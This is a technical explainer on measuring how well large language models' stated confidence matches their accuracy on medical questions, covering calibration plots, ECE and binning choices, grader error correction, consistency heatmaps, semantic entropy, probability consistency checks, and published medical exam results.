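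Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, instead assume that the stated probabilities are right and use repeated resampling to find how far the observed frequencies would stray by chance. They draw the resulting "consistency bars" around the diagonal instead of around the points. If the invented model's 95 per cent were accurate, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that between 53 and 60 of the 60 answers were right, so the bar would run from 0.88 to 1.00. The observed 0.80 is well below it. At a stated confidence of 0.60, the bar would run from 0.33 to 0.87.

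*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses bands of this kind by default because most readers want to know whether chance alone could explain the gap. An interval around the point is better for judging how large the gap might be. Both methods usually assume that the answers are independent. Ten questions about the same patient, or ten replies to the same question, carry less information than ten unrelated questions, so the true margin in those cases is wider than the plotted one.

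Small samples also push the ECE upwards. Chance moves some points above the diagonal and others below it, but the ECE counts only the size of each gap, so these errors add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model with the same three bins of 60, 25 and 15 answers would still have an average ECE of about 0.04. With ten times as many answers, this would fall to about 0.014. An ECE of 0.05 from a hundred questions may therefore be only noise, while the same value from ten thousand would be a real (if small) miscalibration.

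### Bins and tied values

The choice of bins can change both the plot and the ECE. Dimitriadis and colleagues grouped the same 92 rain forecasts into 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got drastically different plots.

Wide bins can hide errors that go in opposite directions. Suppose the invented model had got all 15 of its "60 per cent" answers right. That bin would be underconfident by 40 points, and the ECE with three bins would be 0.18. With all the answers in one bin, the average confidence would be 0.86 and the accuracy 0.80, so the ECE would be only 0.06. Narrow bins hold few answers each, so the accuracy measured in each one is noisy.

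One remedy is to use bins with equal numbers of answers, so that none is nearly empty. This works well when confidence is spread out, but language models tend to repeat a few figures. If the invented model's 100 answers go into four bins of 25, the 60 answers at 0.95 must be split across three bins, and their placement depends on something irrelevant, such as their order in the file. In the worst case, all 12 wrong answers fall in the same bin. The plot would then have one point at 52 per cent accuracy and another at 100 per cent, both for the same stated confidence.

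The choice of bins affects published results. Dai and Wang calculated the ECE of GPT-5.2 on the same general exam questions as 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty equal-width bins, and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. A paper could therefore halve its reported calibration error by changing only the bins. Dai and Wang recommend looking at the distribution of the confidence figures before interpreting any calibration score, which seems a sensible minimum.

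Other methods set the bins from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a rule called ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting line that never goes down. Wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, the method merges the neighbouring groups. If only 14 of the 25 answers at 0.80 had been right, their accuracy of 0.56 would be lower than the 0.60 in the group below, so the method would merge the two groups and give both an accuracy of 23 ÷ 40, or 0.575. The analyst has no settings to choose, so two people with the same data will draw the same plot.

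This stability depends on assuming that higher confidence never goes with lower accuracy. That is reasonable for weather forecasts, but language models are sometimes less accurate when they state higher confidence. An isotonic plot would hide this reversal by showing a flat line, so it is worth looking at the unmerged points too.

Błasiok and Nakkiran object to ECE on more basic grounds. Even with unlimited data, an arbitrarily small change in a model's stated confidence can produce a large change in the exact, unbinned ECE. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent confidence has an ECE of zero. If it instead states 70.01 per cent on its right answers and 69.99 per cent on its wrong ones, accuracy is 100 per cent at the first figure and zero at the second, and the ECE jumps to about 0.42, although no reader would notice the difference.

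Their remedy, smoothed ECE, replaces bins with a moving average. To estimate accuracy at 0.90, it uses all the answers but gives more weight to those with confidence near 0.90. The bandwidth, which their method chooses automatically, controls how quickly the weights fall off. In one of their illustrations, the error was 0.161 with 15 bins and 0.138 with smoothing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) instead fixes the bandwidth at 0.05 so that its results are comparable with older work that used bins of that width. *V-ECE* (2026) also avoids bins, but trains a classifier to estimate accuracy. For ordinary ECE, the classifier mainly has to predict correctly whether accuracy is above or below the stated confidence.

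For stated confidence, the best plot is often the simplest, with one point for each confidence value the model uses and the number of answers beside it. Dai and Wang's six models each used only 15 to 28 different values. Isotonic regression can then merge the rare ones. Smoothing is more useful for token probabilities, which differ for almost every answer.

### Pooled groups and missing answers

A point on the diagonal may be an average of groups that are far from it. Suppose that eight of the invented model's 15 answers at 0.60 were about drug doses and all were right, while seven were about skin conditions and only one was right. The combined accuracy is still 9 out of 15, which matches the stated 0.60, but a dermatologist relying on that figure would get a right answer only one time in seven. Changing the bins cannot reveal this, because all 15 answers have the same confidence. The only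 remedy is to draw a separate plot for each group that matters, which requires more answers.

A model's accuracy at a given stated confidence varies with the subject. Dai and Wang found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 per cent confidence, it was right on 83 per cent of general exam questions, 79 per cent of arithmetic problems and 75 per cent of questions about common misconceptions. The pooled figure hides this 8-point spread, and none of the three tasks is close to medicine.

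Answers can also be missing from the plot. Dai and Wang excluded replies that did not follow the required format, which is common practice, and refusals usually have no confidence figure to plot. If the invented model had refused 20 further questions, its plot would look the same, but a hospital would want to know that it had correctly answered only 74 of 120 questions (62 per cent).

Counting refusals as failures can also distort the result, since declining to answer may be the best thing a model can do. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared a model's original confidence figures with adjusted ones, first excluding refusals and then counting them as failures. In their second experiment, the adjusted figures were worse by 0.017 Brier points when refusals were excluded, which was within the margin of error. Counting the 32 refusals as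 failures increased the difference to 0.051, which was outside the margin of error. The safest course is to report the number of refusals next to the plot, and to give the result both ways if the choice matters.

### Deciding which answers are right

The values on the vertical axis depend on how the answers are graded. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade consistently against an answer key, but the options help the model. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on medical exam questions with and without the options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent when the options were removed. They did not measure stated confidence, but a model with those accuracies that wrote "85 per cent" every time would look well calibrated with the options and badly overconfident without them.

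Answer keys contain mistakes too. A practising physician reviewed samples from four medical question sets for *Medmarks* (2026) and found questions that nobody could answer as written, including one that referred to a missing summary. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians answered 319 exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. Each clinician agreed with the key on 51 to 59 per cent of them, and on 97 questions neither of the first two clinicians chose the key's answer. Some of these questions may simply be hard, and differences between British and American practice may explain some of the disagreement. But a model that disagrees with the key on such a question has not necessarily made a medical error.

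The best-measured case is MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical risk scores calculated from patient notes. The original answer key used clinical details that GPT-4 extracted from the notes. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, 2025) recalculated the answers with newer models. They had physicians work through 50 cases chosen because the new answers disagreed strongly with the original key. The physicians, who mostly worked without seeing either answer, agreed with the new answers 74 per cent of the time and with the original key 20 per cent of the time. Because of how the cases were chosen, 20 per cent is not typical of the whole key, but Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27 per cent of the original test answers are wrong or impossible to calculate.

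Scoring with the original answer key understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. On a calibration plot, a perfectly calibrated model would therefore look overconfident by about that much on average.

Nananukul and Kejriwal used a less laborious way to find suspect answer keys. They flagged questions that all 12 of their main models had missed and on which at least eight gave the same answer. A person still has to inspect the flagged questions, since models can make the same mistake.

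Free-text answers need a person or another model to grade them. Physicians can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, but they are expensive and do not always agree. If they rate answers on a scale, someone has to decide which ratings count as correct, and a stricter cut-off lowers every point on the plot. Automatic matching against a list of reference answers is cheap but crude. In Feng and colleagues' first experiment, which tested general knowledge, a strict text match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

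Model graders make fewer mistakes, but they tend to err in one direction. Feng and colleagues tested a grader that judged each reply right or wrong using only the reference answers. It rejected 19.8 per cent of correct answers and accepted 2.7 per cent of wrong ones. The table applies those rates to the invented example, and does the same for an invented lenient grader that accepts every correct answer and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

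| Stated confidence | True accuracy | With the strict grader | With the lenient grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The strict grader more than doubles the ECE. The lenient grader reduces it by a third and makes the model look underconfident at 0.60 confidence, where it is perfectly calibrated. The lenient grader is more dangerous in medicine because it makes confidence in wrong answers look justified.

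If people also grade a sample of the answers, researchers can estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The corrected accuracy is then:

(measured accuracy + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the strict grader's top bin, this gives (0.647 + 0.973 − 1) ÷ (0.802 + 0.973 − 1) = 0.80, which is the true value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the error rates and the test itself.

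The correction works only if the error rates apply to the answers being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two models can reverse their ranking while the result still looks certain. The same can happen with the bins of a calibration plot. If a model writes its confident answers in standard textbook terms and its doubtful ones in roundabout phrases, a grader may well wrongly reject more of the doubtful ones. Using one correction for every bin would then leave the slope of the line wrong.

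Feng and colleagues show how such errors can lead researchers to choose the wrong confidence figures. In one of their cases, the model gave a correct answer with a stated confidence of 1.00, and an adjusted version lowered this to 0.72. With a human grade, the original figure has a squared error of 0 and the adjusted one 0.08. Text matching marked the answer wrong, which changed the errors to 1.00 and 0.52 and made the adjusted figure look better. Whenever a grader rejects a correct answer, the lower confidence figure gets the better score. Over 141 answers, the adjustments chosen with text matching seemed to improve the Brier score by 0.239, but they worsened it by 0.103 when humans graded the answers.

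## How does a consistency heatmap test an answer and its stated confidence?

The term "consistency heatmap" has no standard definition, and what one shows depends on what its rows, columns and colours represent. Three layouts cover most uses.

### Questions by repeated askings

The simplest layout has one row for each question and one column for each time it is asked. The table below shows three questions that a hypothetical model answered five times each, always with a stated confidence of 95 per cent.

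| Question | Asking 1 | Asking 2 | Asking 3 | Asking 4 | Asking 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First drug for anaphylaxis | adrenaline | adrenaline | adrenaline | adrenaline | adrenaline |
| Antibiotic for Lyme disease in pregnancy | tetracycline | tetracycline | tetracycline | tetracycline | tetracycline |
| Target of the cancer drug sotorasib | KRAS G12C | KRAS G12C | KRAS G12D | KRAS G12C | KRAS G12D |

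The sotorasib question comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model that sometimes gave the right target (G12C) and sometimes the wrong one (G12D) under identical instructions. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that contradictory answers like these suggest the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

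The heatmap uses one colour for the most common answer in each row and another for any other answer. The rows for anaphylaxis and Lyme disease are a single colour, while the row for sotorasib has both. Even a reader who has never heard of sotorasib can tell from this row that the stated confidence is wrong, because the two targets given for the drug exclude each other and cannot both have a 95 per cent chance of being right.

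The heatmap cannot show which of the other two answers is right. Adrenaline is correct and tetracycline is a drug doctors avoid in pregnancy, but both rows are solid and both answers have a stated confidence of 95 per cent. The tetracycline answer is a consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives however the question is put, and anyone who accepted every solid row would accept it.

Sorting the rows by stated confidence, highest first, helps when there are more questions. If the stated confidence is informative, solid rows will gather at the top and broken ones at the bottom. A broken row near the top deserves attention first, because the model stated high confidence in an answer it did not repeat. Sorting helps little with a saturated model because most rows tie. If the confidence varies between repeats, the row can show the average, or a second grid can show the individual figures.

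### Three measures of agreement

The agreement score is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Pairwise agreement is the share of all possible pairs of replies that match. Five replies make ten pairs, and in a 4–1 split the four matching replies make six matching pairs, so pairwise agreement is 0.6. Entropy measures how widely the replies spread over different answers. If p is the share of replies that give a particular answer, then:

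entropy = −(sum over answers of p × log₂ p)

For a 4–1 split this is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.722 bits.

| Split of five replies | Agreement score | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.722 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.971 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.371 |
| All different | 0.2 | 0 | 2.322 |

The agreement score is the easiest to explain, but it is the same for a 3–2 split and a 3–1–1 split, while the other two measures differ. Some papers use natural logarithms for entropy, which makes values about 31 per cent smaller (0.673 for a 3–2 split), so entropy values can be compared directly only if they use the same unit.

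The agreement score is not the probability of being right, although it runs up to 1 like stated confidence. For the Lyme disease question, the agreement score is 1.0 but none of the answers are right.

### Prompts against prompts

A square heatmap has a row and a column for each version of a prompt, and each cell shows how often two versions gave the same answer across a set of questions. Suppose versions A and B agree on 90 of 100 questions, but version C agrees with A on only 70 and with B on only 68. C's row and column will be paler, so C is the version to look at. The grid is made without an answer key, so it cannot show whether C is better or worse than the others.

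The diagonal compares each version with itself, so it usually contains only ones. It is more informative to run each version twice and enter how often the two runs agreed. If version A's two runs agree on only 91 per cent of questions, its 90 per cent agreement with version B is about as high as one could expect.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* contains a grid of this kind for stated confidence. Its rows and columns are the seven confidence prompts described earlier, and each cell holds the correlation between the figures that two prompts produced. Prompts that differed only in the scale or the key word correlated more closely with one another than with prompts that asked for a phrase such as "Highly Likely". Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones, especially when they had to pick a phrase from a lettered list. Correlation is a lenient test, since two prompts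 can correlate perfectly even if one always produces a figure 20 points lower than the other.

### Stated confidence against agreement

The third layout does need an answer key. It sorts the questions by stated confidence in one direction and by agreement score in the other, and colours each cell by the share of most common answers that were right. Here is an invented example with 200 questions, each asked five times:

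| Stated confidence | All five agree | Four agree | Three or fewer agree | Whole row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 or more | 84 of 100 right (84%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 109 of 150 (73%) |
| Below 95 | 20 of 25 right (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

Accuracy is 73 per cent for answers with higher stated confidence and 62 per cent for those with lower, but nearly all of this difference comes from agreement. The grid shows this because accuracy is almost the same in both rows of each column. A calibration plot would show only the overall difference, which would make stated confidence look somewhat informative. A hospital that already knew the agreement score would learn very little more from the stated confidence.

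The grid also shows how many errors neither consistency nor stated confidence would reveal. The model repeated 16 of its 60 wrong answers five times with at least 95 per cent confidence, and these are in the top left cell. As with a calibration plot, the grid should show the number of answers in each cell.

### Grouping answers by meaning

All these measures assume that someone can tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy when the answers are multiple-choice letters and harder when they are sentences. For example, "Give adrenaline" and "the first-line drug is epinephrine" share no important word but recommend the same drug.

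Farquhar and colleagues introduced a widely cited solution in *Nature*, called semantic entropy, which is entropy calculated over meanings instead of wordings. It works as follows:

1. Ask the question several times (they used ten).
2. Put the first reply in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later reply with one member of every existing group. If each of the two replies implies the other, given the question, they belong together. A reply that matches no group starts a new one.
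4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

GPT-3.5 judged whether one reply implied another. The standard version weights each group of replies by their token probabilities. A simpler version counts the replies in each group, so it also works when a model's token probabilities are unavailable. It performed about as well.

The tests covered six open models and five sets of questions, including one from the life sciences. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated over exact wordings. The measure closest to stated confidence was the probability that the model gave to the token "true" when asked about its own answer, and its AUROC was 0.698. The models are old now, so these results are better evidence for the value of grouping answers by meaning than for how current systems would perform.

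Grouping can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, some replies gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in two groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. "Amoxicillin" and "amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day" would split in the same way. That split doesn't matter if the question was which drug to give, but it does if the question was what to write on the prescription, where the dose is needed. A grouping rule therefore has to take the question into account.

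Grouping can also be too loose. A judge that overlooked the last letter would group G12C with G12D and turn the sotorasib row solid. *Calibration Is Not Enough* used GPT-4o to group answers, and two people checked a sample and approved 97.5 and 96.5 per cent of the groupings. Those were short answers to general questions, and medical names that differ by a letter or a digit may well be harder to group. GPT-4o also had instructions to ignore expressions of doubt, so "maybe Venus" counted as "Venus". That is reasonable for comparing answers, but it discards any confidence the model expressed in words.

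Long answers need an extra step, because two paragraphs can agree on some facts and differ on others. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. The same approach could work for a discharge summary, but it would take much more computation than checking a one-line answer.

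Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It was not meant to catch consistent errors, and they exclude mistakes that a model has learned from its training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* nevertheless describes it as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". That seems too generous, because the five tetracycline replies form one group with an entropy of zero, so the gate would let them through.

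### Does the figure change when the answer does?

A model's stated confidence should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should usually change when the answer does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tested this for ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on 11 models and four sets of short factual questions. It used three measures, none of which needs an answer key:

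- **Robustness.** Reword the instruction in ten ways and keep the replies that mean the same as the reply to the default wording. Take the standard deviation of the confidence figures for those replies, average it over all the questions and subtract the result from 1.
- **Stability.** Put the same prompt ten times, group the replies by meaning and make the same calculation for the largest group.
- **Sensitivity.** Find the average difference in confidence between replies in the largest group and replies in the smallest. Compare it with the average difference within the largest group, and average the gap between the two over all the questions.

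The invented model that always writes 95 would score a perfect 1 for robustness and stability, and 0 for sensitivity. Real models came close to that pattern. Their stated confidence had the high robustness scores given earlier, scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for stability on each set of questions, and scored only 0.057 for sensitivity. When a model switched to an answer with a different meaning, its stated confidence typically moved by about 6 percentage points more than when it switched between answers with the same meaning.

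The sensitivity of stated confidence was 0.084 when the two answers were both right or both wrong, and only slightly higher, at 0.089, when one was right and the other wrong. For the probability of the token "true", sensitivity rose from 0.231 to 0.347. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend much more on the question than on which answer the model gave.

A simulation in the same paper shows why an ordinary calibration test can miss this. In 100,000 imaginary questions with ten answers each, one simulated estimator based its confidence on the actual difficulty of the question, regardless of the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would look excellent. But it would give amoxicillin and tetracycline the same confidence for the same patient, so it could not help a doctor choose between them.

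The high averages for robustness also hide some rows in which the results varied widely. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters was asked which element has the symbol Ti. Its answer meant the same under all ten wordings of the instruction, but its stated confidence was 100 per cent under five of them and zero under the other five. A heatmap of the individual figures would show this variation.

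### Checking the figures against one another

We can check whether a model's stated probabilities obey the rules of probability even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested forecasts of future events this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The same checks would work for a diagnosis if the questions asked for the probability of a condition.

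The negation check asks for the probability of a claim and, separately, for the probability of its opposite. The two should add up to 1, and the violation is:

|P(claim) − (1 − P(opposite))|

Suppose a model gives an 80 per cent chance that a patient has appendicitis and, in a new conversation, a 45 per cent chance that the same patient does not. The second figure implies a 55 per cent chance of appendicitis, so the violation is |0.80 − 0.55| = 0.25. At least one figure must be wrong, but the check cannot show which.

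The paraphrase check puts the same question to the model in several wordings. The violation is the largest difference between any two of the resulting figures. If three wordings of the appendicitis question give 80, 70 and 85 per cent, the violation is 0.15.

Fluri and colleagues counted a violation above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9 per cent of the negation pairs and 12.5 per cent of the paraphrased questions. For the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 52.6 and 30.8 per cent.

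In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) objected that these measures treat all gaps of the same size alike. Figures of 50 and 60 per cent for a claim and its opposite give a violation of 0.10, as do figures of 89 and 1 per cent. But the second pair implies either an 11 per cent or a 1 per cent chance that the claim is false, and for a dangerous condition that difference could affect whether a doctor orders a scan.

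Their alternative treats the model's figures as prices at which it must accept bets, and calculates the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against it. For a claim with probability p and an opposite with probability q, this is:

violation = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The violation is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.057 for figures of 89 and 1 per cent, and about 0.010 for 50 and 60 per cent. The paper uses the value of 0.010 as its threshold for failure. The appendicitis figures give −2 × ln(0.663 + 0.300) = 0.075, well above the threshold.

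By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 52 to 58 per cent of the negation checks and 53 to 56 per cent of the paraphrase checks, depending on the set of questions. These rates are not comparable with GPT-4's, because this threshold is stricter. Paleka and colleagues also tested other rules, including the rule that a claim cannot be more probable than something that follows from it. For example, perforated appendicitis cannot be more likely than appendicitis. o1-mini broke this rule in 18 to 27 per cent of cases.

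The negation check quickly exposes saturation. A model that answers 95 per cent to every question would give that figure for both appendicitis and its absence, a violation of 0.90 because the two should sum to 1. But as Paleka and colleagues point out, a model that always answered 50 per cent would pass both the negation and paraphrase checks, though its answers would give a doctor no information. A model that gave 95 per cent for a wrong diagnosis and 5 per cent for its absence would also pass the negation check.

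There is also little evidence that a model that passes one check has good probabilities in general. Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, those with fewer negation violations tended to have better Brier scores on questions from prediction markets (a correlation of 0.60) but worse scores on questions written from news articles (−0.36). Some rules about conditional probabilities were better predictors of Brier scores on both sets of questions. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

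### Rerunning and rewording

Rerunning a question with the same wording tests how much the answer depends on chance in the choice of tokens, while rewording it tests how much the answer depends on details of the text that should not matter. Suppose a model names tetracycline five times under one wording and amoxicillin five times under another. Each wording has an agreement score of 1.0 on its own, but the combined score is 0.5, so rerunning only the first wording would miss the disagreement.

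Rewording a question seems to reveal many inconsistencies that rerunning it misses. When Fluri and colleagues asked the model the same question four times in identical words, the variation accounted for less than 20 per cent of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, even small changes to the instruction, such as "provide an answer" instead of "answer the question", could change the reply. On average, between 64 and 88 per cent of the ten wordings gave the same answer as the default (which is itself one of the ten), depending on the set of questions. The software always chose the most likely token, so chance should have had almost no effect.

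Rewording a question can change its meaning. If a paraphrase of the Lyme disease case drops "28 weeks pregnant", tetracycline becomes a reasonable answer, and the heatmap would then show a disagreement caused by the paraphrase rather than the model. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand for this reason, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* kept the original questions and changed only the instructions.

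### Temperature, repeats and cost

Agreement between reruns also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the replies will be nearly identical and a solid row means very little. At higher temperatures, it picks unlikely tokens more often.

Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. The chance that five replies all agree is then 74 per cent at 0.5, 33 per cent at 1 and 14 per cent at 2. Only the temperature differs between these cases, so two heatmaps are comparable only if they use the same temperature. Farquhar and colleagues used 1, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* used 0.7 for its repeated questions.

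In the same example, at a temperature of 1, the model gives the less likely answer one time in five, but five repeats would still produce a solid row for a third of such questions. This share falls to 11 per cent with ten repeats and about 1 per cent with twenty. Five repeats are enough to find badly unstable answers, but a solid row of five is weak evidence that the answer is stable.

Repeating questions quickly becomes expensive. Asking 200 questions five times each takes 1,000 calls to the model, and asking each question in five wordings, five times per wording, takes 5,000. Grouping the replies by meaning adds to the cost. With the method of Farquhar and colleagues, ten replies that all mean the same thing need 18 judgements of whether one reply implies another, and ten that all differ in meaning need up to 90. *Calibration Is Not Enough* saved money by asking GPT-4o to sort all ten replies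 at once.

Another check needs only one extra call to the model. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) asked each question normally, then asked it again with the answer already begun by a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". They tested four phrases on about 2,000 general questions with an old GPT-3 model. The model repeated its answer 83 to 90 per cent of the time when the answer was right, and 33 to 48 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Phrases expressing doubt and phrases expressing certainty gave similar results.

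In one of their question sets, the model got about 345 of 1,000 questions right. With "It must be", about 286 of those right answers and 215 of the 655 wrong ones stayed the same. So 88 per cent of the answers that changed were wrong, but only 57 per cent of those that stayed the same were right.

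## How well does stated confidence match accuracy on medical exam questions?

On multiple-choice medical exams, the published calibration errors of recent models are mostly between 6 and 15 percentage points, and most of that error is overconfidence. The error depends heavily on the questions and on how researchers ask for the model's confidence, so a result from one exam doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

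### Six models and 20 specialties

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of Indian medical exam questions, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. They first told each model that it was an experienced physician and asked it to explain its answer and pick an option. In a second prompt, they repeated the question and the model's answer and asked for a score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). The table gives averages over the 20 specialties.

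| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, but its ECE was 50 per cent larger. A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its ECE. If all of Gemini's calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was 99.8 per cent, so it must have stated 100 almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average was at most 94.6 per cent. Claude may therefore have come first partly because it habitually states lower confidence, rather than because it recognises its mistakes better. Boie and colleagues also raise this possibility, which accuracy and ECE alone cannot confirm or rule out.

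The second prompt may also have affected the figures. It asked the model to rate the "uncertainty" of the answer on a scale where 100 means certain, which is easy to misread. It seems to have put the answer in the user's message, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state much lower confidence in an answer presented that way. Someone who asks a chatbot how sure it is might see higher figures.

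Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin, the specialty with the highest accuracy, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, the one with the lowest. A model that states about 95 per cent confidence in every specialty will have a wider gap between confidence and accuracy where it makes more mistakes, which may be enough to explain the pattern. Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology has more training data and clearer right answers, but they did not control for difficulty. The threefold range is probably somewhat exaggerated, because it compares the highest and lowest of 20 small samples. All six models also answered the same 100 questions in each specialty, so a few mistakes in the answer key would have raised the ECE of all six.

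Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, also found differences between specialties when they tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 fields. Their breakdown uses semantic entropy, the measure of agreement between repeated answers, because it did better than stated confidence overall. In paediatrics, a version of DeepSeek-R1 got about 89 per cent right and Llama-3.1-70B about 85 per cent, but Llama was better calibrated. On speech and language pathology, every model scored between 27 and 35 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Three of the same models scored over 90 per cent on clinical psychology. A faulty answer key could explain the low scores in speech and language pathology as easily as a hard subject could.

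Testoni and Calixto also sorted the questions into six types. Questions about procedures were among the hardest, and only one model answered more than 70 per cent of them correctly. Definitions were the easiest for most models. The entropy signal was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the harder types. A small Llama model with 3 billion parameters had the best discrimination on every type, although it was one of the least accurate.

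### What an ECE of 0.10 means

If a model with an ECE of 0.10 is overconfident at every level, its average confidence is 10 points above its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 100 per cent, so accuracy cannot exceed 90 per cent and at least one answer in ten must be wrong. Boie and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations "at a rate of at least one in ten decisions".

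Those wrong answers need not be confident ones, though. A model that always states 60 per cent confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.10 without ever stating high confidence. Underconfidence also counts towards ECE, so a model that always states 90 per cent confidence and is always right has the same ECE.

A low ECE doesn't rule out confident errors either, since even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten answers wrong when it states 90 per cent confidence. In the table above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest ECE but got more answers wrong (11.4 per cent) than Gemini 2.5 (9.6 per cent), which has a much higher ECE. Measuring the rate of confident errors requires choosing a confidence cut-off and counting the wrong answers above it.

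### GPT-4o in three studies

Two earlier studies also tested GPT-4o, with quite different results. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties. They used the original wording and two rewordings of each question, for a total of 1,965. Each model had to divide 100 per cent among the four options. GPT-4o got 73.8 per cent right with an average confidence of 63.0 per cent, so it was underconfident by about 11 percentage points.

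In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models about 2,500 US medical licensing questions from the MedQA dataset and asked for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each. GPT-4o answered 89 per cent correctly, and the typical confidence score for every model was between 90 and 100.

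These studies used different questions and different prompts, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in results. Asking a model to divide 100 per cent among the options probably lowers its stated confidence, but not for every model. In the study by Omar and colleagues, the older GPT-4 still had an average stated confidence of 84.1 per cent and an accuracy of 66 per cent.

Of the other 12 models, five had average confidence at or below their accuracy, and seven had average confidence 18 to 34 points above it. Discrimination was poor in both groups. Across all the models, confidence averaged 76.1 per cent on right answers and 74.4 per cent on wrong ones. Llama-3-70B had the widest gap, at 5.9 points, and four models gave slightly higher confidence on wrong answers than on right ones.

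Omar and colleagues also report that weaker models tended to state higher confidence, with a correlation of −0.40. With only 12 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. Their small P value seems to come from counting each model once for every specialty.

Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability, which here means the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen option. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for the small Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token probability had a higher AUROC for all nine models, including 0.87 for GPT-4o.

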